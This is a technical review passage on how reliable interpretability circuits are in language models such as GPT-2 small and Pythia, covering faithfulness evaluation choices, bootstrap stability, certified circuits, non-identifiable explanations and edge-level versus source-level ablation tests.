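The necessity and specificity checks show that the circuits are relevant and that an arbitrary set of several hundred edges would not do. They are less informative about overfitting, because the random sets did not go through a search and so had no opportunity to fit the prompts. Agreement with earlier studies is independent of the reward, but these circuits have between 480 and 1,175 edges, and a circuit that large can easily touch most of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP layers. The unseen behaviors test whether the policy transfers, not whether individual circuits hold on unseen prompts, because the policy still uses the faithfulness score to guide its choices on each new behavior.

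*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses separate prompts for discovering and evaluating circuits. It runs each discovery method with 30 random seeds per task and compares circuits of the same size from the same method. The more faithful circuit sometimes performed worse on held-out prompts. For one method under zero ablation, choosing the more faithful circuit in these misranked pairs lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. The average loss across all pairs would be smaller, because this figure excludes the pairs that faithfulness ranked correctly.

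### Choosing the evaluation afterwards

A researcher can also leave the circuit alone and choose a test that makes it look good. Consider just four of the choices that affect a faithfulness score:

- three replacement values (zero, mean or resampled activations)
- two component types (nodes or edges)
- two position rules (all positions or only those the circuit specifies)
- two averaging orders (before or after dividing)

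Together they give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 procedures. Suppose each procedure would pass a worthless circuit 5% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least one passes it is:

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

The true figure would be lower, because the procedures are not independent. They test the same circuit in the same model, usually on the same prompts, so a circuit that passes one is more likely to pass another. The two averaging orders also use the same logit differences. If the averaging order never changed whether a circuit passed, there would be only 12 distinct procedures, and the figure would fall to 46%. If all 24 always agreed, the figure would be 5%. Real procedures fall between independence and full agreement, but they can disagree considerably, since the IOI circuit scored 87% and about 150% under different methods.

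A researcher who gets a strange result may reasonably suspect the ablation and try another. But if they stop looking for a better test as soon as the circuit looks good, the reported score is biased upward, even if they acted honestly.

Seth and colleagues' results show how much a method's score can depend on the choice of test. They ran six discovery methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and tested each circuit in two ways. When they replaced the complement with corrupted activations, EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG, tied for first with 1.00, while CD-T, which traces contributions through the network without gradients, scored 0.89. When they replaced the complement with zeros, CD-T came first with 1.00 and EAP-GP fell to 0.22. A paper that reported only one of these tests could therefore show a perfect score for either method.

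### Separate prompts and choices fixed in advance

The basic way to guard against fitting a circuit to its prompts is to keep some prompts out of the search. In their IOI comparison, Seth and colleagues used 256 prompts for discovery and another 256 for evaluation. Researchers who also tune a threshold or choose among several circuits need a third set for those decisions, because a set that influences a choice is no longer a fair test of the result.

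Held-out prompts from the same template protect only against fitting particular names and objects. To find out whether a circuit depends on the template itself, researchers need new wordings, such as the IOI variants. CircuitKIT can generate some of these by paraphrasing a prompt or adding an irrelevant sentence. In the refusal experiment, paraphrasing did not change the circuit's score, and swapping the subject and object of a sentence lowered it by only 0.05. But the test covered only variants that kept the prompt's length, because the library rejected the others.

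Researchers who test a circuit on separate prompts can still choose an evaluation that favors it. To prevent this, they can write down the replacement value, component type, token positions, score and passing threshold before they see any results. They can still try other procedures later if they label them as exploratory. A single procedure chosen in advance may still be a poor one, for example because it is unusually lenient or harsh.

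Researchers can also report the result under every evaluation choice that suits the claim. When several choices do, as is often true of the replacement value, the full range of scores is more informative than any single score.

The refusal circuit's score depended on what replaced the activations outside the circuit, so testing only one replacement would have given a misleading picture of what the circuit can do by itself. With corrupted activations, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. With zeros, the normalized score was −2.61, and the model leaned further toward complying with harmful requests than it normally does with harmless ones.

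## Would the same procedure find the same circuit again?

Testing a circuit on held-out prompts shows whether it works on new examples, but not whether a new search on those examples would pick the same edges. Researchers usually search once and publish the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat the circuit a search finds as an estimate, like a poll result, and measure how much it varies from one sample to the next.

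### The score behind each edge

For a clean prompt x and its corrupted partner x′, the effect of an edge e is the change in the output score when the edge carries its corrupted activation:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, a′) − Y(x, a)

Y is the output score, such as the logit difference, and a and a′ are the edge's activations on x and x′. A researcher can calculate this exactly for one pair of prompts. But a circuit should describe a whole task, so methods such as EAP average the effect over n pairs:

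Ŝ(e) = [S(e, x₁, x′₁) + … + S(e, xₙ, x′ₙ)] / n

They then keep only the edges with the largest averages. The averages depend on which prompts are in the sample, and because of the cut-off, a small difference in averages can determine whether an edge is included in the circuit.

Suppose edges A and B have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.09, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If each effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, 100 prompts give standard errors of 0.005 and 0.0045. Assuming independent errors, B will outrank A in about 7% of samples. If the standard deviations are 1.5 times the means, B will outrank A in about 31% of samples with 100 prompts and 16% with 400.

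Méloux and colleagues found spreads of this size when they calculated exact effects for every edge in GPT-2 small on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean, and with EAP's gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean. When the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the error to 5% of the mean. That error is still a problem when many edges have similar scores near the cut-off, and the extra noise in the gradient estimates makes the problem worse.

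### Searching again with different prompts

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, which creates a new dataset by drawing prompts from the original with replacement. Some prompts appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. They ran EAP-IG on 100 such datasets and compared every pair of resulting circuits. They also repeated the search on new datasets from the same generator and on paraphrased prompts.

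The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. For two circuits of the same size, an index of 0.561 means they share 72% of their edges, and 0.790 means they share 88%.

The bootstrap changed the circuits most, which is odd because entirely new prompts should disturb an average at least as much as a resample of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. Judging by the results for each model, the set-ups may also have differed in other ways. In the table, "error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

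| Task | Model | Bootstrap: error | Bootstrap: Jaccard | New datasets: error | New datasets: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
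| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for the two Llama models disagree with the full model on about two-thirds of prompts. With new datasets, this error rate falls to 0.15 and 0.22, and the overlap between circuits roughly doubles. Part of the instability may therefore come from circuits that describe the model badly, which a researcher would have rejected anyway.

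But poor fit cannot fully explain the low overlap. The Llama circuits for subject-verb agreement fit even worse and overlap more, while those for Greater-Than fit much better and still overlap by only 0.33 to 0.42. Circuit size also affects the index. With seven edges, swapping one lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75. GPT-2's perfect overlap on subject-verb agreement comes from a circuit with one edge, which the search returned every time.

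Some of the variation also comes from how edge scores are estimated. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient between the corrupted and clean inputs by the total change in activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes CEAP, which instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step and adds up the products. Suppose an edge's activation stays constant in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and rises by 4 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 4 × 1 = 4. CEAP gives it 2 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0, which is more sensible because the activation never changed while the output was sensitive to it. Across four GPT-2 and Pythia models and three tasks, CEAP circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much as EAP-IG circuits or more, and were comparably faithful.

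EAP-IG can also be quite repeatable. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used it to study how models choose between living and non-living nouns in prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". They ran it three times on each of four models, using a different set of 500 prompts each time, and the circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. Large circuits overlap more by chance, but even two random circuits with 13% of the edges, about the size of the largest ones here, would overlap by only 0.07.

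These results are closer to those of Méloux and colleagues than they first appear, because drawing new samples of prompts is more like using new datasets, which gave 0.790, than like bootstrapping. Stability was also easier to achieve in the animacy study because all its prompts use one template, the researchers kept only those on which the model clearly made the intended distinction, and they enlarged each circuit until its faithfulness reached 85%.

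### Searching again with different settings

Changing the search settings can alter a circuit more than changing the prompts does. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations that differed in the gradient method, the replacement value, and whether they summed scores across prompts or took the median. The lowest overlap between any configuration's circuit and the median circuit of the seven was 0.071 for IOI and 0.086 for Greater-Than. The researchers conclude that the configurations isolate different artifacts of noisy scores.

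The IOI figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. It compares a circuit of nine edges with one of six, and they share one edge. All seven IOI circuits have between 3 and 12 edges and disagree with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so we can learn little from them about whether the configurations would agree on a good circuit. The Greater-Than figure is more troubling, because the two circuits have nearly the same error, about 0.2, but share only three edges. One has 10 edges and the other has 28, so even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one, their index would have been only 10/28, or 0.36.

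A low Jaccard index can therefore reflect a difference in circuit size as well as disagreement about edges. In the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B, one configuration returned 448 edges for IOI and had a Jaccard index of 0.016 with the median circuit, which has seven edges. The index takes this value when the larger circuit contains all seven.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the settings much more widely. It specified 15,840 combinations of settings in advance for IOI in GPT-2 small, all based on published code, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The mean overlap between two circuits was 0.14, and the median was 0.04. Differences in size again explain part of this. The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, a third of them have only 10, and a 10-edge circuit can overlap a 200-edge one by at most 0.05.

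Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement, like one a company might file with a regulator, giving the circuit's size and where in the network most of it lies. Nearly half of the circuits lay mostly in early layers and 44% mostly in late layers. When the statements named only the layers, 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits still had different statements.

The random seed, which selected the prompts, had almost no effect on these statements. Two circuits led to different statements 73% of the time. Fixing the seed lowered this rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it by 14 points. Individual edges may still have varied across seeds, because many edges can change without moving a circuit from early layers to late ones.

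The discovery method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. When the circuits consisted of heads and MLP layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

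Searches that use different data and settings can still agree on a core of edges. Méloux and colleagues varied both together and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. About half of those were in at least 10% of the circuits, and a handful were in more than 80%. The most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

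### Variation that follows the prompts

An edge's effect can vary widely across prompts without being noisy. Suppose an edge always has an effect of 0.15 when the right name comes first and 0.05 when it comes second. If the prompts are evenly split, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Méloux and colleagues found the same relative spread for exact effects, but in this example the spread comes entirely from a difference between two kinds of prompt.

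Franco and colleagues found that circuits for single IOI prompts clustered by name order in one model and by wording in another. They found similar clusters in mGPT, a multilingual model, using IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by sentence template and then by language, and circuits from more closely related languages were more alike. Differences between the languages' circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with differences in syntax, although four languages give only six pairs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a sharper division for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where two groups of templates produced circuits with almost no edges in common.

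If a dataset mixes families, the average changes with the proportions in the sample. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the proportions, but the resulting circuit may still combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrated this with an equal mix of two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit from the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least matching the scores of circuits found on each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Researchers could not have told from the mixed circuit's high faithfulness that the dataset contained two tasks.

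The study therefore groups prompts by their edge scores before searching, then finds a circuit for each group. It tested this method on pairs of variants of the same task. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant, and the method put the two variants into different groups every time. In four of those seven, the circuits from different groups also clearly worked on different variants, compared with two of the seven under random grouping. The other 129 pairs had subtler divisions, and for them grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than grouping at random.

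### Reporting stability and keeping recurring edges

Méloux and colleagues recommend running at least 100 bootstrap searches and reporting the average overlap between circuits along with the variation in their error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in the table meets that standard under the bootstrap, and its circuit has a single edge.

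A fixed threshold is much stricter for small circuits. A seven-edge circuit fails if one edge changes, while a 1,000-edge circuit passes even if 110 do. The index also treats all edges as equally important, so a circuit can score badly even when only its weak edges change. Reporting how often each edge appears would show this.

A circuit can also be stable without being correct or unique. ACDC, for example, always keeps the same one of two redundant components if it tests them in the same order, so it repeatedly misses the alternative. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data or a better estimator might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Instability does not prove that the model has several mechanisms either, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that overlapped by only 0.37 but gave equivalent outputs.

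Several methods use repeated searches to choose a circuit's edges. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used the bootstrap to identify edges with consistent scores. Their circuits were more faithful on the MIB benchmark, though the researchers also changed two other parts of the selection procedure. *CIRCUS* (2026) calculates edge scores once, applies many pruning settings to them, and keeps only the edges that survive every setting. This removes edges that depend on one choice of threshold, but a single set of scores cannot reveal which edges depend on the sample of prompts.

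How much of a circuit recurs across prompts depends on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then kept the parts that appeared in at least half of that task's circuits. With EAP-IG, these recurring parts made up 88.6% of a typical prompt's circuit when the parts were heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons.

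### A guarantee against changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn repeated searching into a mathematical guarantee. Their method deletes each prompt with probability p, runs an ordinary discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, after an allowance for sampling error. The guarantee covers up to r changes to the dataset, each of which adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

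r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The formula follows from how rarely a run sees the changed prompts. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all r of them and the run proceeds as before. The edge's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and it stays at or above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5. For IOI, Anani and colleagues set τ to 0.90 and p to 0.95, which gives r = 9. Nine changes could lower an edge's share from 90% to 53%, but not below half. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

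The paper describes the certified circuit as one that "provably remains unchanged", but it proves only that each certified edge keeps its majority. For example, an edge that appears in 91% of runs passes a 90% threshold. Replacing one prompt could lower its share to 86%, and a new certification would then leave it out. The guarantee also does not cover changes to the replacement value, the score or the discovery algorithm.

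Larger values of r require deleting nearly all the data. The largest, 59, comes from a Greater-Than test with 100 prompts and p = 0.99. Each run keeps one prompt on average, and if the deletions are independent, 37% of runs keep none. An edge must appear in more than 95% of runs to qualify, so it would have to appear in most of the runs with no prompts. The guarantee at that setting therefore depends heavily on what the algorithm returns when given no prompts.

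Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small, where EAP-IG was the underlying algorithm. On IOI, the certified circuit matched the ordinary EAP-IG circuit's 100% accuracy with 13% of the model's edges instead of 30%. On Greater-Than, it needed 1% instead of 4%. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses, its accuracy was 91%, compared with 85% for ordinary EAP-IG. For each of these language tests, they reported results for the values of τ and p that gave the highest accuracy, which may have inflated the gain. In the image experiments, a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs was more accurate than a single search, and the certified circuits were more accurate than the vote.

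## Do two different circuits mean two different mechanisms?

When two searches return circuits with different edges, the model may have two mechanisms, or the circuits may be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. In a very small network, researchers can list every circuit that would pass their tests. They can't do this in a large model, so they don't know how many alternatives a search has missed.

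### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logical functions and counted the explanations that met the field's usual criteria. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They adapted the term "non-identifiable" from statistics to describe cases where several incompatible explanations meet the same criteria equally well.

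They searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that always gave the right output. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. To do this, they chose a threshold that divides a neuron's activations into 0 and 1, then looked for a gate, such as AND, that would produce those values.

The algorithm-first search started with a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Each possible placement of those values in neurons was tested by patching the neurons' activations from one input into another and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. A placement counted as perfect if it passed for every pair of inputs. The table gives the results for two XOR networks of the same size.

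| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that reproduce XOR perfectly | 85 | 59 |
| Gate interpretations across all circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas with a perfect placement | 2 | 4 |
| Perfect placements | 159 | 12 |

In the first network, each circuit has an average of 536 interpretations. Perfect scores could not identify a single explanation because each test checks only part of an explanation. The circuit test compares outputs, and a network with spare neurons can produce the right outputs in many ways. The gate test requires only that each neuron's values be consistent with those of the neurons feeding it.

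Many of the counted explanations, however, differ only slightly. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and they come from only six ways of setting the thresholds. Within each of the six, the interpretations differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of inputs that it never receives. One neuron is a NAND gate at one threshold and a NOR gate at another, so it must have at least three levels of activation, for zero, one and two active inputs. An explanation that allowed three values could cover both gates. The four formulas that fit the second network are also all versions of "A or B, but not both". The large totals therefore exaggerate how many different mechanisms the criteria allow. The criteria do still allow several circuits, and the same formula fits in several places, since either of two neurons can serve as "A or B".

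As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are lower bounds, because the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

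Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations for each function, probably because the network had fewer spare neurons. The reduction stopped being statistically significant beyond four functions.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid ones. Adding the intact earlier layers to any of these gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the problem does not disappear with size. But the circuits differ only in a few neurons near the output, which is weak evidence of different mechanisms.

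### Two pathways that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* isolates one cause of such ties in an even smaller model. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, copy it and feed an OR gate, so the output is overdetermined. The table shows the outputs of the model and of each possible circuit, with nodes outside the circuit set to 0. In the last two columns, a researcher also forces one node to 1, which has no effect on a circuit that excludes that node.

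| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary faithfulness test uses only the first two columns, and A alone, B alone, and the circuit with both nodes all pass it perfectly. If we prefer the smallest circuit, we reject the one with both nodes, which is the only complete description, and A and B remain tied. No general preference for simplicity can break that tie, because swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged.

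The forced values do separate the candidate circuits, since only the circuit with both nodes matches the model in every column. Adding interventions to a test can reduce the number of circuits that pass perfectly but never increase it. The completeness test for the IOI circuit relies on the same idea. The researcher knows which interventions will separate the candidates in the two-pathway model, but finding them in a language model is an unsolved problem.

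### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same kind of ambiguity in language models. Their prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, after which the model should predict the target. The rule is the same on every prompt, so the researchers could vary the words without changing the task.

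They sorted words into four bands by how often each appears in the training data of the Pythia models. To avoid confusing rarity with other properties, they used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They then ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with fresh prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

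The circuits looked specialized. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, although the Jaccard index differed by only 0.013 to 0.032. In the four largest models, circuits for rare words tended to be larger than those for common words. The share of a circuit's edges that appeared in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest.

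The researchers tested whether these differences mattered by running each circuit on the other conditions' prompts. A specialized circuit should do well on its own band and poorly on the others.

| Model | Overlap between bands (Jaccard) | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
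| Pythia-1B | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

On average, the circuits lost only two or three points when tested under a different condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". The mismatch also appeared between searches on the same band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three searches, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other searches' prompts as on its own.

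Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, is an exception to the averages. Its circuits found with the two more common bands scored 72% on the two rarer bands, while circuits found with the rarer bands averaged 83% on them. Circuits found with rarer words did not show a similar drop on common words. Size may explain this, because the circuits for rare words contain more edges and may include most of the edges that matter in the other circuits. Even so, the circuits in this model are not fully interchangeable.

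The paper's headline figure is a "transfer efficiency" of 81% to 97%. To calculate it, the researchers start with a core of edges found in all five conditions, add one condition's own edges, and divide the average accuracy gain on the other conditions by the gain on that condition. The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition. But in all five models, the gain on the condition the edges came from equals the whole circuit's advantage over the core to three decimal places, so the researchers seem to have added all the circuit's edges outside the core. The figure therefore reflects how well whole circuits transfer and provides little information about the edges found in only one condition.

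A second search method, EAP-IG, gave a similar result. It chose quite different edges from ACDC, with a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.60, and its circuits were at most 4.6 points more accurate on their own condition. At ACDC's circuit sizes, the EAP-IG circuits for the larger models performed very poorly, so the more useful comparison is with EAP-IG circuits 1.5 to 5 times as large. Those circuits were not much more accurate on their own condition either.

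### The core that the circuits share

If the circuits describe one mechanism, it might consist of the edges they share. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a strict core of edges found in all five conditions and a looser core of edges found in at least three. The strict core kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. In every model above 70 million parameters, the looser core closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit.

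Redundancy could explain why the strict core does so badly. Suppose copying needs one of two interchangeable edges, and ACDC keeps one in three conditions and the other in two. The strict core fails because it contains neither edge, but the looser core keeps the edge that appeared three times. A small change in the prompts can change which edge ACDC keeps. Consistent with this, when the researchers scored edges separately with EAP-IG, those found in only one condition tended to rank near or below the cut-off, while those found in all five ranked well above it.

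Unlike pathways A and B, the circuits are probably not separate mechanisms. Removing any one of the 75 circuits from its model reduced copying accuracy to 0.44% or less. If another circuit had been fully independent, it would have kept working, as B does without A. The circuits must share something necessary for copying, even though many of their other edges are replaceable. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results do not establish whether the models also contain several independent pathways, and that finding out would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

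### Testing edges or testing their sources

The strict core's failure would have been easy to miss with a source-level test, which is more lenient than an edge-level test. An edge-level test keeps only the circuit's edges and corrupts all the others. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected.

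Suppose node A sends a signal to nodes B and C, which pass it to the output. The path through B adds 1 to the logit difference and the path through C adds 2, so the full model's logit difference is 3. A circuit search finds every edge except the one from A to C.

| Edge | In the circuit? | Edge-level test | Source-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | Yes | Clean | Clean |
| A to B | Yes | Clean | Clean |
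| A to C | No | Corrupted | Clean |
| B to output | Yes | Clean | Clean |
| C to output | Yes | Clean | Clean |
| **Logit difference** | | **1** | **3** |

The source-level test restores the missing edge because A also sends an edge that is in the circuit. The circuit gets a perfect score even though it lacks an edge responsible for two-thirds of the behavior.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on the strict core:

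| Model | Edge-level accuracy | Source-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30% | 51% |
| Pythia-160M | 62% | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 51% | 99% |
| Pythia-1B | 42% | 99% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12% | 97% |

The 85-point gap in the largest model applies to this core, not to the complete circuits. The complete circuits already reach 88% accuracy in the edge-level test, so a source-level test could raise their accuracy by at most 12 points. The problem is most serious for incomplete circuits, which are the most important ones for a test to detect.

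A source-level test can support a claim about which components matter, but not about how they are connected. The strict core includes the heads that one would expect to do the copying, so the source-level score does carry some information. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the target word have edges in the core. The more lenient test does not always give the higher score; the IOI circuit was an exception.

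### Would the tests detect two mechanisms?

A transfer test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a difference that existed. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two mechanisms. The first token of each prompt is one of two cues. After one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy whatever followed it. After the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorized during training.

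The researchers trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they ablated whole groups of components. In six of the seven models, removing the attention heads after the first layer disabled copying but not the memorized answers, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the opposite. They ran their full procedure on those six models, with the criteria for success fixed in advance.

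This time the circuits differed in function as well as structure. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21 and were only 58% accurate on the other rule when choosing between the two rules' answers. All six models met the criteria.

The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms in the easy case where one depends on attention and the other on MLPs. The researchers excluded the seventh model because its memorized route also used attention, and a pretrained model's mechanisms could overlap at least as much. The control does not show whether the procedure would detect two copying mechanisms that share most of their heads.

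The main result also held on a second task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Across three frequency bands with matched word lengths, circuits were 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate on their own band, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the five models. The looser core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better from common words to rare ones than the reverse. The asymmetry in the copying task is therefore not a general effect of word frequency.

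### Differences too small or too fine to see

In the copying experiment, the smallest home advantage that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting ranged from 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The observed advantages were 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute these advantages to resample ablation, because the effect disappeared under zero ablation.

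That explanation is plausible but not well established. Zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so there was little advantage to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models grew to 5–7 points but was not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialization remains possible.

The tests could also miss differences within an edge. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still appear to share it. When the researchers estimated each position's contribution to the shared edges, the bands differed slightly more than repeated searches on one band did. They did not search for separate circuits at each position.

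An edge can also carry different information on different prompts, as Franco and colleagues found for the signals that reach name mover head 9.9. Whether two circuits are identical therefore doesn't determine whether they involve the same computation. Breaking components down into learned features might reveal differences in computation, but Bayat Makou and colleagues did not do this.

They did try exchanging internal states between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, when they copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another, the output followed the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between same-band and cross-band pairs. But the exchange worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. This is good evidence that the bands represent the answer in the same way,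 but weaker evidence that they compute it in the same way.

The models do process rare words differently in one respect, settling on their final prediction at 78% to 90% of the network's depth, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The cause is unknown, but the same delay appears in the full models and in the circuits, so the circuit search did not create it.

### Is there one right circuit to find?

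Researchers who think a network runs one particular algorithm have reason to want stricter criteria, because a criterion that accepts incompatible explanations cannot identify that algorithm. In the two-pathway model, two extra interventions were enough to leave one circuit, which supports their view. Causal tests also ruled out 52 of the 56 formulas for the second XOR network. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not resolve the remaining ties. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out, but they have not shown that this would leave a single explanation.

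Others judge an explanation by what it lets people predict or control, so they can accept several explanations at once. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system differently but make the same predictions. The Pythia results support this view for some purposes, since most of a model's circuits predict copying about equally well, and removing any one of them stops the copying. But an explanation that is useful for prediction can be misleading for control. In the two-pathway model, the circuit with only A predicts every ordinary output, yet removing A would not change the behavior.

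Bayat Makou and colleagues focus on what the circuits share. They recommend running at least three searches, keeping the edges that appear in most of them, and testing the circuits on one another's prompts before claiming that they are different mechanisms. The looser core's high accuracy is the best evidence for this approach. But a majority vote can discard a real alternative. If three searches on the two-pathway model found A twice and B once, the vote would keep A and discard B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead recommends reporting every explanation that the evidence cannot rule out. Here, that means reporting that either pathway is enough to produce the output.

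## What should a circuit be compared with?

Even a faithfulness score as high as 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score as well. In van Breda and Acar's experiments, circuits with no components met the faithfulness threshold for addition and multiplication. Tests of necessity have a similar weakness, because removing almost any large part of a model does some harm. A researcher therefore needs to know what result the same test produces when there is no reason to expect a good one.

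A circuit can be compared with random sets of edges from the same network, or with whatever the full search finds in a network that never learned the task.

### Three strict tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed five statistical tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Each starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may contradict. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, and the researchers reject it when the p-value is under 0.05. Below, s(M), s(C) and s(C̄) are the task scores of the full model, the circuit alone, and the model with the circuit ablated.

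Three of the tests hold the circuit to an ideal standard. The equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt:

H₀: |P(s(C) > s(M)) − 1/2| < ε

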